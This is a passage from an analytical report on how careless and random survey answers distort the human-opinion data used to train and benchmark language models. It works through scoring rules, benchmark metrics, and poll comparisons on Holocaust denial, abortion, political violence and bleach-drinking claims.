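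Random clicks favor models whose answers are too spread out. A developer could raise A's score by making it answer at random a tenth of the time, because its answers would then match r exactly. The extreme case is a model that always guesses uniformly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) report in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that such a guess was on average 0.363 away from the human answers in total variation. GPT-4 was 0.550 away when they read its answers from the probabilities it assigned to each option, but 0.229 away when it wrote out the percentages. If a tenth of those human answers were random clicks, the uniform guess would be 0.403 away from the sincere answers.

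The same bias could affect a finding about instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improves scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowers them where human answers are spread out, partly because it concentrates the model's answers on fewer options. Some of that spread may come from careless clicks, but random clicks change a distribution least when it is already fairly even, so they are unlikely to explain much of the loss on the most divided questions. They are more likely to hide part of the gain on questions where people mostly agree.

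### Training on careless answers

Many developers both train and test models on human answer shares. The usual training objective then trains the model to reproduce r, including the careless answers, because of a property that statisticians usually consider desirable.

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on how the outcome compares with it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution that the outcomes come from. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Such rules encourage honesty, because misstating the probabilities can't improve a forecaster's expected score.

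Cross-entropy is a scoring rule of this kind. It penalizes a model by −log a(y) when a person gives answer y, where a(y) is the probability that the model assigned to that answer. Averaged over all the answers in the data, the penalty is

−Σ r log a = H(r) + KL(r‖a),

where H(r) is the entropy of the observed answers. The model cannot change H(r), and the second term is smallest, at zero, when a = r. On the consensus item, a model that answers r gets an average penalty of 0.977 bits. Model B gets 0.982 and model A, which is right about what people believe, gets 1.026. Training would therefore push A away from the sincere answers and toward the observed ones.

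Training on individual answers gives the same result as training on the shares, because the penalties for individual answers add up to the same total. Collecting more answers does not help either, because a sufficiently flexible model will only learn the part of the shares that comes from careless answers more precisely.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, train models in this way on the answer shares of groups in US surveys. Their loss is KL(r‖a), which has the same minimum as cross-entropy. They chose this direction because it penalizes a model for giving too little probability to common answers. It also penalizes a model for giving too little probability to common careless answers.

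To show how well any method could do, Suh and colleagues repeatedly sampled the human respondents and measured each sample's distance from the full group. The average distance on OpinionQA was 0.031, against 0.178 for a uniform guess. This human benchmark reflects sampling error but largely leaves out the effect of careless respondents, because they are in both the sample and the full group. If a tenth of the answers were random clicks, a model that matched the sincere answer shares exactly would still be 0.020 from the full group (0.178 × 0.1/0.9), about two-thirds of the sampling figure. The real rate of careless answers may well be lower, because OpinionQA's answers come from a carefully recruited Pew panel.

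Label smoothing, a common training technique, comes close to adding careless answers on purpose. It replaces the majority label with a mixture, (1 − α) of that label plus α spread evenly over all the options. This is the contamination formula for a question on which attentive people all agree. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared label smoothing with training on the real label shares from 100 annotators, who had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

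With α at 0.5, the error on the clearest third of the items was 0.265, compared with 0.121 for models trained on the real shares. On the most ambiguous third, the smoothed models did slightly better, with an error of 0.143 against 0.167. Adding an even share to every target therefore does the most harm where people agree, as the arithmetic predicts. The analogy with careless answers is imperfect, because 50% is a very high rate of carelessness and Kohli measured error against labels that may include careless ones. Compared with training on the bare majority label, milder smoothing at α = 0.2 reduced the overall error from 0.226 to 0.175, because the bare label leaves out real disagreement.

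That last result supports the case for training on human shares. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that variation between annotators "isn't noise" and that reducing it to one label makes models falsely confident. This is a good argument against majority labels on ambiguous items, but a model trained with cross-entropy learns the variation caused by careless answers just as it learns real disagreement.

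Using a different distance would not fix this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition on learning from disagreement, reports that the organizers replaced cross-entropy with the Wasserstein distance and the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation. Both are still smallest when the model's answers equal r. A developer who knows ε and q can fix the problem by training the model to match (1 − ε)a + εq to the data, because the loss is then smallest when a = p. With the wrong ε or q, however, this would teach the model to suppress real minority views or to keep some of the noise.

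### Tests that reward rare answers

A model's predictions can be close to a group's answers overall and still miss a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over three answers and a model that predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0). The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model gives zero probability to an answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend checking separately whether models preserve answers that are rare "but credible".

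Credibility is hard to judge from the shares alone. In their example, random clicking would have to reach 30% to account for all of the third answer's share, so most evaluators would be right to protect that answer. On the consensus item, where the limit was 14.5%, a model that never gives option 4 or 5 might be omitting only noise.

Some measures reward spread without comparing it with human answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) counts the options that get more than 0.1% of the probability, and measures entropy and tail mass (the probability outside the most popular answers). It treats a higher count as broader coverage and a higher tail mass as more exploration of unlikely alternatives. If only the top answer counts as popular, tail mass on the consensus item is 0.10 for the sincere answers and 0.17 for the observed ones, and would be 0.80 for a uniform guess.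 If attentive people were unanimous on a five-option question, a random-clicking rate above 0.5% would raise the count of options from one to five.

Other tests look for answers that a simulated population never gives. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), simulated panels of up to 500 respondents never chose 66 of 128 answer options when each respondent had to commit to an answer. The paper says the missing options "are not obscure", so careless human answers are unlikely to explain most of them. Careless answers would matter more if a later benchmark applied such a count to consensus questions. If 10% of the human answers to a five-option question were random clicks, an option that no attentive person chooses would still get 2% of the answers, or ten people in a panel of 500, and a model that correctly left it out would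 fail.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) represent each person by 100 answers and measure the distance to the nearest simulated person. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, so the score depends on the people who are hardest to imitate, and divide it by the same figure for distances between humans. The only screening they describe is a minimum of 10 valid answers per person. Someone who clicked at random through a long survey has an unusual combination of answers, so they are likely to be among the hardest to imitate.

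The division removes part of this problem. Random clickers are about as far from each other as they are from attentive people, so they increase the human distances too. But two straight-liners who choose the first option throughout give identical answers. If there are enough straight-liners, each has a close human neighbor but no close neighbor in a model that simulates only attentive people. Adding some simulated straight-liners would then improve that model's score.

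### Single answers and panel averages

Other benchmarks ask for one answer per question and check it against an individual person's answer. Accuracy is highest when a model always gives the most popular answer, so the maximum is the majority share. On the consensus item, this maximum falls from 0.90 to 0.83 with 10% random clicking. This score doesn't reward pluralism even when the data are clean. A model that samples its answers from p would match a randomly chosen person 81% of the time without careless answers and 75% of the time with them. In both cases, it would match less often than a model that always gives the majority answer.

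If researchers score against a panel's majority label instead, random clicks matter only when they change that label. With three annotators, at least two choose the popular answer 97% of the time with clean data and 92% with 10% random clicking. With nine annotators, at least five choose it 99% of the time or more in both cases.

For ratings, researchers often correlate the model's scores with the average human rating across many items. Three quantities determine the ceiling. B is the variance between the items' true averages, W (here a variance, no longer the Wasserstein distance) is the variance of individual ratings within an item, and n is the number of raters per item. The reliability of the panel averages is

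reliability = B/(B + W/n),

and the highest correlation that a perfect model can expect is its square root. With n = 10, B = 0.5 and W = 1.0, reliability is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.91.

Now suppose that 20% of the ratings are random clicks on a five-point scale and that the items' true averages center on the midpoint, 3. Every item average moves a fifth of the way toward 3, so B is multiplied by 0.8 squared and falls to 0.32. The variance formula from the single-question case gives a new W of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 1.28. Reliability drops to 0.71 and the ceiling to 0.85.

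*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of ceiling to compare language models with people who rated how strongly properties such as color or pleasantness apply to a word. The average of eight raters had a reliability between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the word's context, which gives ceilings between 0.85 and 0.92. The model's correlation was 75% to 81% of the ceiling. The estimated reliability already reflects any random clicking, so dividing by the ceiling corrects for it without identifying the careless raters.

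Some published ceilings are correlations between two groups of people. Noise in both groups lowers this correlation, so it equals the reliability rather than its square root. In the worked example it would be 0.83 with clean data and 0.71 with noise, and a perfect model could beat both. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) estimates a human ceiling of this type at about 0.97 for the kinds of associations that people list for abstract words. The best of 21 models reached 0.38. Random variation in the human averages cannot explain a gap that large.

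Random clicking barely lowers the correlation ceiling when the panel is large and the clicking rate is the same for every item. With 1,000 raters per item, the ceiling in the worked example is 0.999 without noise and 0.998 with it. Equal noise turns each true average μ into 0.8μ + 0.6, which moves the averages closer together but keeps their order and relative spacing, and correlation measures only those. Adding raters does not correct the distances between a model's answers and the panel averages. An item with a true average of 1.2 appears at 1.56 however many people rate it, so a model that answers 1.2 is still 0.36 away.

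Noise that varies across items can lower even the large-panel ceiling, especially if all the items are near-consensus. Suppose the true averages of a set of condemned acts center on 1.2 with a variance of 0.05. If the rate of random clicking averages 20% but varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ceiling is about 0.70 even with unlimited raters. The items with the most careless answers look the most acceptable, which obscures the small real differences. A benchmark of only obvious moral wrongs could therefore give a perfect model a poor correlation.

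### False differences between groups

Carelessness can also vary between groups of people. Suppose two groups have identical sincere views on the consensus item, but 5% of answers in the first group and 20% in the second are random clicks. In the data, 3.9% of the first group and 9.6% of the second agree that hurting animals for fun is fine. The true figure is 2% in both. In general, when two groups share the same sincere distribution,

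r₁ − r₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂)(q − p).

The false difference is largest on consensus items, because p is far from the distribution of random clicks on those items. Here the total variation distance between the two observed distributions is 0.105.

Such false differences distort tests of steerable pluralism. Santurkar and colleagues compare models with 60 US demographic groups and test whether telling a model to answer as a member of a group brings it closer to that group's answers. In the example, a model that gives the sincere answers for both groups would be 0.035 away from the first and 0.14 away from the second, so it would seem to represent the second group poorly. To score better, it would have to express more tolerance of cruelty when answering as that group, a stereotype created by the data. Santurkar and colleagues warn against optimizing for their dataset indiscriminately, partly because matching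 a group's answers may be undesirable. False group differences are another reason for caution, since the recorded answers may not be the group's views.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest guarding against stereotyping by including questions on which the groups hardly differ and checking that the model doesn't produce a false difference. But unequal carelessness makes groups appear to differ especially on consensus questions, so the evaluator might discard the best control questions. This safeguard works better if the evaluator first estimates ε for each group.

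Selecting questions because groups disagree on them makes the problem worse. Hu and colleagues choose questions with significant variation between demographic groups for the part of their benchmark that tests group simulation. Meister and colleagues draw their OpinionQA questions from a set on which groups often disagree. This is a sensible way to find real differences, but it also favors questions on which unequal carelessness has widened the gap. False differences are unlikely to dominate on issues that really divide the groups, such as political questions that split Democrats and Republicans. They matter more when a small difference is enough to select a question.

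Weighting can also increase the contamination. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, weights survey answers by demographics to better represent the public. Such weights give more influence to everyone in an underrepresented group, including careless respondents. Suppose people under 30 make up 10% of a sample but 20% of the population, and 30% of their answers are careless, compared with 5% for everyone else. Weighting then raises the contamination rate from 7.5% to 10%.

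If carelessness is equally common in every group and takes the same form, it instead shrinks real differences by the factor 1 − ε. This shrinkage affects the score that Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. They measure how far countries' answers diverge from the cross-country average, then divide the divergence in a model's simulated answers by the divergence in the human ones. A score below 100% means that the model flattens cultural differences, and a score above 100% means that it exaggerates them. When they moved every country in World Values Survey data 20% of the way toward the average, only 62% of the human divergence remained.

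Careless answers would have a similar effect on the human data if they made up 20% of the answers in every country and followed the same pattern. A model that reproduced each country's sincere answers would then score roughly 160%, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it exaggerates cultural differences. If carelessness instead varied between countries that really agree, the measured human divergence would be too high, and the same model would seem to understate cultural differences. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that response styles and sample composition may contribute to the differences between countries. Their score measures only the size of those differences, so it cannot separate these influences from culture.

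## Polls that compare samples on moral and political questions

How much these distortions matter depends on how common careless answers are. Some of the evidence comes from asking the same question of two samples, one of which probably contains many more careless respondents.

### The Holocaust and abortion questions

The December 2023 poll by The Economist and the polling firm YouGov, which had the surprising abortion figures, made headlines for a different question. In its opt-in sample, 20% of adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." Pew Research Center asked 5,140 adults that question and four others from the poll, including the one on abortion, on January 16–21, 2024. These adults belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, which recruits its members by mail but surveys them online. Pew weighted the answers to match the adult population on gender, race, party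 affiliation, education and other traits.

In Pew's sample, 3% of adults in every age group, including those under 30, agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Three other probability-based surveys from 2023 had found that 26% to 28% of young adults opposed abortion, close to Pew's 23% and far from the opt-in poll's 48%. Some age differences remained in the better sample. For example, young adults were still less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist.

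Pew would not have worded the Holocaust question this way, because "is a myth" is ambiguous and people tend to agree with whatever statement an agree/disagree question presents. But the wording was the same for both samples, so ambiguity can explain the gap only if it confused the volunteers much more than the other sample.

### How much carelessness the gaps require

Suppose the attentive young people in the opt-in poll held the same views as those in Pew's sample. Then, as calculated earlier with the mixture formula, at least about 32.5% of the under-30 answers on abortion must be careless, even if all the careless answers were restrictive. On the Holocaust question the minimum is 17.5% (0.17/0.97). The table shows, for three rates of carelessness, what share of the careless respondents must have picked the answer that widens the gap.

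| Careless share of under-30 answers | Must agree that the Holocaust is a myth | Must give a restrictive abortion answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 100% | impossible |
| 32.5% | 55% | 100% |
| 46% | 40% | 77% |

On a five-point scale where two options count as agreement, a random click has a 40% chance of landing on one of them. Random clicking could therefore explain the Holocaust figure if nearly half of the supposed under-30s did it, but it could explain the abortion figure only if more than nine in ten did.

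Other opt-in surveys suggest which rates of careless answering are realistic. In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked an opt-in sample whether they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine. 12% of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of people who said they were Hispanic and 2% of those who did not. The true share rounds to zero, so nearly all of the 12% must come from careless people. If every careless person says yes, ε is 12%, which is too low to explain the results for either question in the December poll. If half of them do, ε is 24%, which is enough to explain the results for the Holocaust question but not for the abortion question.

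In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) used four such trap questions in a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Between 6% and 10% claimed each of these things: to have visited the International Space Station, to have served on a rare type of icebreaker, to use a social network that Pew had made up, and to have received payments from an agency that ceased to exist in 1920. In total, 18% made at least one of these claims. These respondents averaged fewer than two claims each, so at most about a third of them can have said yes to all four, which means habitual yes-saying is only part of the problem.

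The same survey measured carelessness on a real political question, whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the country legally, by showing the two possible answers in random order. Among respondents under 30, 42% chose "should not be allowed" when it came first and 27% when it came second. If attentive people ignore the order and careless people always take the first option, the careless rate ε is the difference, 15%, and the share of attentive people who chose "should not be allowed" is 0.27/0.85, or 32%. If careless people take the first option only three times in four, the careless rate is 30% and the attentive share is 28%. Attentive people may also lean toward the first option, but probably not by much. The order made a difference of only 2 points among respondents who had declined to give their names and addresses, a group that Mercer considers mostly genuine.

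If 15% to 30% of young volunteers answered carelessly and leaned toward agreeing, they could account for most or all of the Holocaust gap. Explaining the abortion gap would require a slightly higher rate of careless answers, even if every one of them favored restricting abortion.

False ages alone can't explain the difference. If older people claimed to be young but answered sincerely, the Holocaust figure wouldn't change, because every age group in Pew's sample had the same 3%. Older Americans are more restrictive on abortion, but in an April 2023 Pew survey with slightly different wording, only 39% of them wanted it illegal in all or most cases. Even if every "young" respondent had actually been older, sincere answers would have fallen well short of 48%.

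False ages matter when the people who lie about their age also answer carelessly, because their answers are then concentrated in one small age group. In the December poll, 7% of all adults agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. If under-30s made up a fifth of the weighted sample, they contributed 4 of those 7 points, and the rate among everyone else was just under 4%, close to Pew's 3%.

The remaining possibility is that young volunteers really are more conservative on abortion than other young people. In *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith*, Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024) compared opt-in samples with benchmarks and found large errors in some subgroups that were unlikely to come from differences in who volunteers. They found that bogus answers were especially common among people who identified as young or Hispanic. In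 a comment on the paper, Elliott (2024) singles out deliberate misreporting of demographic characteristics as its new discovery.

Still, their result doesn't rule out a real difference on this one question. If 17.5% of the young respondents were careless and all of them gave restrictive answers, 37% of the attentive ones must have opposed legal abortion, rather than 23%. If 30% were careless in the same way, the figure is 26%. So careless answers probably produced most of the abortion gap only if they were both very common and strongly one-sided.

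### Support for political violence

Westwood and colleagues looked for careless answers within each sample instead of comparing two samples. They ran four survey experiments in 2021 with about 4,900 people in total. The first used the news story about the driver who hit political opponents and tested attention by asking respondents to name the state. The second and third used the same test with an invented murder in Iowa. In the first study 31% of respondents failed, and in each of the others 19% did, even though the first two studies had already removed people who rushed or failed an earlier attention check.

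In the second study, 34% of those who failed called the politically motivated murder justified, compared with 4% of those who passed. In the third study, which used a different survey panel, the figures were 28% and 6%. The inattentive people's answers depended on the question format. In the first study they split fairly evenly between "justified" and "unjustified", but when a question offered five options with a neutral midpoint, they most often chose the midpoint.

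Respondents also answered the general question from earlier polls about whether their own party is justified in using violence. This time the scale was balanced, so random clicks count as support 40% of the time instead of 80%. The table shows the percentage who expressed support.

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 55% | 21% | 32% |
| Study 2 | 43% | 26% | 29% |
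| Study 3 | 41% | 19% | 23% |

In the second and third studies, the people who failed came close to the 40% that random clicking would produce.

In the paper's best-known result, the median estimate of support for violence falls from 18.5% in earlier polls to 2.9% in its own experiments. The paper does not divide this drop between carelessness and wording, but the third study allows a rough division. Excluding people who failed the test lowers support on the general question from 23% to 19%. Among those who passed, no more than about 3% supported the specific murder. Carelessness accounts for about 4 points of this roughly 20-point drop, and the change of question for about 16. The split is nearly the same if the question is changed first, which lowers support in the full sample to roughly 7%. Carelessness had a larger effect in the first study, where it added 11 points to support on the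 general question.

Misunderstanding does not explain all of the 16 points, because the two questions cover different acts. "Violence" includes a scuffle at a protest as well as a murder, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the other. In the fourth study, respondents chose a sentence for a man convicted of a politically motivated crime. Between 20% and 25% thought community service was enough for injuring someone by throwing rocks, while 2.6% of the attentive respondents thought it was enough for murder.

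Carelessness also made aggression and support for violence look more closely related than they are, because inattentive people tended to score high on both measures. On the general question, support was 82 points higher among the most aggressive respondents than among the least aggressive. The difference was 67 points among people who passed the test, and 20 points when they answered the specific question instead. Any benchmark that groups people by their survey answers runs the same risk, because careless answers can affect both which group a person is placed in and what view is attributed to that group.

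The political scientists Kalmoe and Mason, who had popularized the general question, disagreed with this analysis in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* (2022). They accept that truly inattentive people should be left out, but they call the name of a state an insubstantial detail in a 100-word story. They note that the appendix of the paper they criticize mixed up the states itself. They also argue that aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to endorse violence, so failing the test does not make their endorsement insincere.

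Their other argument is that support in their own survey ranged from 1% to 80% depending on the question, with the 80% being for the violence of the American Revolution. Such a wide range does show that most respondents paid attention to the content. It also limits how many can have been clicking at random. If careless respondents had split evenly between yes and no on the question that got 1%, they could have been at most 2% of the sample. Either that sample was unusually attentive, or its careless members mostly gave the harmless answer.

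Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, in *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason* (2022), answered that their findings hold with other attention checks, and that an independent team had found the same bias using a different check and different questions. They added that, besides discarding the inattentive respondents, they had calculated bounds that account for them. If those respondents could hold any view, support for the murder in the third study lies between 1% and 25%. If at most 20% of them sincerely support it, the upper limit drops to 6.9%. The bounds answer the complaint about discarded people, but the 6.9% figure can be rejected by anyone who believes that a much larger share of inattentive people sincerely support the murder.

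Later surveys that name specific acts also find little support. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports 3% support for assault, 2.4% for arson and 1.7% for murder. According to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, support for partisan murder was about 3% in the weeks before the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and 1% in the weeks after. Careless respondents can account for at most one percentage point of the later figure. If they were no more common before the assassination and answered the same way, most of the earlier 3% came from people who were responding to the question's content.

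*Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports a much higher figure from a nationally representative survey. In 2024, 26.2% of respondents considered violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political objectives. The survey series drew its respondents from an established panel, Ipsos KnowledgePanel (Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*), so large numbers of bogus volunteers are an unlikely explanation. But each respondent had 17 chances to click the wrong box, and one slip was enough to be counted as a supporter. With a 1% chance of a slip on each objective, 16% of people who reject violence entirely would still be counted. Nobody has measured the actual slip rate, so the share of the 26.2% that comes from slips is unknown, and some respondents may sincerely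 accept violence for some of the objectives.

### Claims of drinking bleach

Unlike researchers who study opinions, Litman and colleagues could ask people for details of what they said they had done. They surveyed 600 Americans in June 2020 and 688 in July. Their checks included word-association questions and claims that no living person could truthfully make, such as having suffered a fatal heart attack. They classed 23% of respondents in the first sample and 33% in the second as problematic.

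In the second sample, 55 people said they had drunk or gargled bleach, soapy water or another household cleaner to prevent COVID-19. The attention and yes-saying checks removed 43 of them. The researchers asked the other 12 whether they had meant to say yes, and only three confirmed it. Two of those three had swallowed the cleaner by accident. The third reported a weight of 1,900 pounds and described the method as "YXgyvuguhih".

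Ordinary checks removed about four-fifths of the claims, and follow-up questions removed the rest. The first sample had no follow-up questions, and about six of the 460 people in it who passed every check still claimed to have swallowed a cleaner. The statement that every claim came from a problematic respondent is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted anyone who failed to confirm an answer as problematic. Several of the researchers also work for CloudResearch, a company that sells a screening service for surveys. But the individual cases are convincing. The nine people who took back their answers had made a simple mistake, and they were about 2% of those who had passed the checks, which is enough to obscure a view that 1% of people hold.

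Even among people who passed the checks, 10% in the first sample and 13% in the second reported a less extreme behavior, using household cleaner on their skin. Removing careless people doesn't remove errors by people who misunderstood the question, as some of these had, including one who had "washed my hands with antibacterial soap".

### What people meant by "yes"

Ryan Kennedy, a researcher at Ohio State, used an AI system to interview people about their survey answers and found respondents who had the American Revolution in mind. *Support for Violence in the U.S* (2025) describes the first round, in which 520 Americans said whether they agreed that "the use of force is justified to remove President Trump from office." The system then asked them open-ended questions about what they had been thinking of. An AI model sorted the interviews, and Kennedy read them to check the results.

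A third of the Democrats agreed with the statement. Of these, 57% had been thinking of legal means, such as impeachment. Only 17 people, about 8% of the Democrats in the sample, seemed to mean that violence was justified now.

In the second round, which Kennedy reported in a follow-up under the same title, 502 people were asked whether political violence is ever justified. Of the 73 who said it sometimes could be, 63 explained that they meant as a last resort, three saw it as a tool to use earlier, and seven were unclear. This suggests that up to about one in ten of the 73 answered carelessly, although the share could be higher because someone who clicked without thinking could make up a reason afterward.

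IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), a summary by Kennedy's institute, attributes most of the "yes" answers to misunderstandings of the questions. That seems right for people who took "force" to mean impeachment. It is less convincing for the question of whether violence is ever justified, because someone who says yes with the French Resistance in mind has understood the question. Readers misinterpret that answer if they take it as a comment on American politics today. If a benchmark includes the same question, these answers belong in the human data, and a model that answers yes 15% of the time would be reproducing a sincere view.

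The interviews also have limits. Kennedy calls the results preliminary, and people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they support violence. IDEA reports that answers became more polarized after the questions were clarified, so the conversation may have changed some opinions as well as revealed them.

### From poll gaps to value references

Researchers usually repeat a poll because its result looks wrong, and the results that look most wrong tend to be rare opinions in small groups. The errors they find there are larger than on most questions. In the immigration example, if 15% of the young respondents always took the first option, averaging over the two orders would give 34.5% instead of the sincere figure of 32%, whereas the opt-in figure for Holocaust denial was more than six times Pew's. *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (Sides, 2024) makes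 a similar point in defense of opt-in polls. YouGov is one of the better opt-in firms, and opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. A value reference from an opt-in sample may therefore be good enough for contested questions but badly wrong for consensus items.

Two polls can match closely even when careless answers are common, because errors can cancel out. In Mercer's unscreened sample, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, close to the true result of 50% and 48%. Removing everyone who failed a trap question put Harris 3 points ahead, further from the true result. The genuine volunteers leaned toward Harris, and the careless answers had hidden this by leaning toward Trump. People who gave nonsensical or otherwise problematic text answers favored Trump by 29 points, although the survey had randomized the order of the names. In an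 earlier study of the 2020 election, people who said yes to almost everything had favored Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suspects that many such respondents name whoever won. An evaluator who assumed random clicks would have corrected both samples wrongly.

Stricter screening can also make a sample worse. Mercer kept only respondents whose names and addresses matched a database of registered voters, which removed 64% of the sample. The share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions rose from 7% to 12%, because the screening removed many honest people who had refused to give their details.

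Probability samples, including the Pew data behind some alignment benchmarks, contain far fewer careless answers, but still some. In a 2023 Pew study that Mercer cites, 1% to 2% of respondents in probability-based panels said yes to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 8% in opt-in samples. If 1% to 2% of the January 2024 sample carelessly agreed to everything, they would account for a third to two-thirds of the 3% who called the Holocaust a myth.

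## Questionnaire studies that add or remove careless answers

The main problem with comparing polls is that they may reach different people. Psychologists avoid this problem by changing the number of careless answers within a single dataset. Some ask participants to answer carelessly, and others remove participants who seem to have done so on their own. These studies measure how careless answers affect the spread of responses more directly than polls do. They also help explain why careless answers can make views look more closely connected than they are, as happened with aggression and support for violence.

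### Careless answers on request

In *Careless responding in questionnaire measures*, Goldammer, Annen and colleagues (2020) had 359 Swiss conscripts rate their platoon leader and their own commitment to the army from 1 to 5. A third answered everything carefully. The researchers told another third to pick any option, whether or not it applied to them, on half the items in each scale. The remaining third had to give the opposite of their real answer on half the items, so that a 5 became a 1. The table shows the average ratings for items about whether the leader treats soldiers as individuals.

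| | Careful | Any option | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.38 | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| Variance | 1.02 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| Covariance between items | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Covariance is positive when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the other, and zero when the items have no linear relationship. Covariance fell sharply in both groups that received unusual instructions. Both groups' means also moved toward the midpoint of 3 and their variances grew, but these two changes were large enough to pass the researchers' strict test only in the opposite group.

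The any-option group can still be used to check the mixture arithmetic, because half of its answers were careless by design. If those answers were spread evenly over the scale, the mean should be halfway between 3.38 and 3, at 3.19, and it was 3.17. Only about a quarter of item pairs would contain two careful answers, so the covariance should drop to about a quarter of 0.45, and it did. The variance should have risen to about 1.55 but was lower, so these conscripts probably chose the ends of the scale less often than an even spread would predict. Calculations that assume an even spread may therefore exaggerate how many careless people choose extreme options.

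The experiment also measured consensus, since all members of a platoon rated the same leader. On an agreement index from 0 to 1, careful members scored at least 0.87 in all 12 platoons. Among careless members, who picked any option, the index was 0 in six platoons. Yet the careless ratings still distinguished good leaders from bad ones. Differences between platoons made up 35% of the variance in their overall leadership ratings, compared with 37% for careful members. Much as with the correlation scores for large panels, noise hid the agreement about each leader but left most of the information about how the leaders compared.

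Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, object that neither instruction produced natural carelessness. Someone who gives the opposite of their real answer must first read the item and work out what they think. The any-option instruction encourages people to scatter their answers, so hardly anyone who follows it will choose the same option throughout. Some real respondents do, including 3.5% of participants in one personality dataset that Denison and Wiernik cite.

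The critics mainly dispute Goldammer and colleagues' conclusion that counting runs of identical answers is useless for detecting carelessness. They object that the experiment included few, if any, people who answered that way. This objection also weakens the finding about variance, because the only group whose variance rose significantly had to pay attention to follow its instructions.

### Careless answers found afterward

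The same researchers also examined 8,838 recruits who had answered a questionnaire under normal conditions. They flagged 33% as careless for answering too fast, contradicting themselves or giving an unusual combination of answers. On the items about individual treatment, the flagged recruits had a variance of 1.30 and a mean of 3.29, compared with 0.86 and 3.71 for the rest. Including the flagged recruits raised the variance from 0.86 to 1.05, or 22%.

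Some of that increase comes from how the researchers chose whom to flag, so the 22% doesn't measure the effect of carelessness alone. The check for unusual combinations, called the Mahalanobis distance, caught 1,740 of the 2,941 flagged recruits. It measures how far a person's answers are from the typical pattern, and a recruit with sincere but extreme opinions can score as high as one who clicked at random. Any group selected this way tends to have a large variance, even if everyone in it was paying attention.

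The flagged recruits' answers were also far from random. Dividing the average covariance by the average variance gives an approximate correlation between items of 0.51 for the unflagged recruits and 0.44 for the flagged ones, compared with 0.09 for the experiment's any-option group. Either many flagged recruits were attentive, or their carelessness was much more consistent than the carelessness planted in the experiment, as Denison and Wiernik would expect. Some straight-liners may also have stayed in the unflagged group, because the researchers dropped the check for identical answers after their experiment.

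Platoons with more flagged recruits rated their leaders lower (a correlation of −0.40). Careless answers could cause this by pulling good ratings toward the midpoint. A leader's rating would then depend partly on who was paying attention. But recruits who dislike their leader may also put less effort into a questionnaire about that leader.

### How careless answers create correlations

Huang and colleagues used a personality questionnaire, a simulation and a survey of employees to show that careless answers can inflate relationships between measures. This happens when attentive people's average answers lie far from the middle of the scale, as they do on consensus items. Researchers had long assumed that careless answers only hide relationships.

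Nearly everyone condemns hurting animals for fun and stealing from a blind person. Suppose attentive people's answers about each act follow the sincere distribution from the earlier consensus example, with an average of 1.17 on the five-point scale. Their two answers are uncorrelated, because those who excuse one act are no more likely than others to excuse the other. Now suppose 10% of respondents click at random on both items. Their two answers are also uncorrelated, but average 3 on each item. A high score on the first item then suggests carelessness, and careless people also tend to score higher on the second. As a result, the two items have a correlation of 0.36 in the combined data.

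The calculation extends the variance formula to two items. If c is the covariance among attentive people and d the covariance among careless ones, the covariance in the combined data is

(1 − ε)c + εd + ε(1 − ε)(μ₁ − ν₁)(μ₂ − ν₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the attentive averages on the two items and ν₁ and ν₂ the careless ones. Here c and d are both zero, and the last term is 0.09 × 1.83 × 1.83, or 0.30. Dividing by the variance of 0.83 gives the correlation. The last term disappears if the attentive and careless averages are the same on either item.

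Straight-liners have a different effect because their two answers always match. The table assumes that they choose each of the five options equally often. In every row, the true correlation among attentive people is zero.

| Views of attentive people | 10% random clickers | 10% straight-liners |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all reject both statements | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Nearly all reject one and endorse the other | −0.36 | −0.12 |
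| Polarized on both | 0 | 0.06 |

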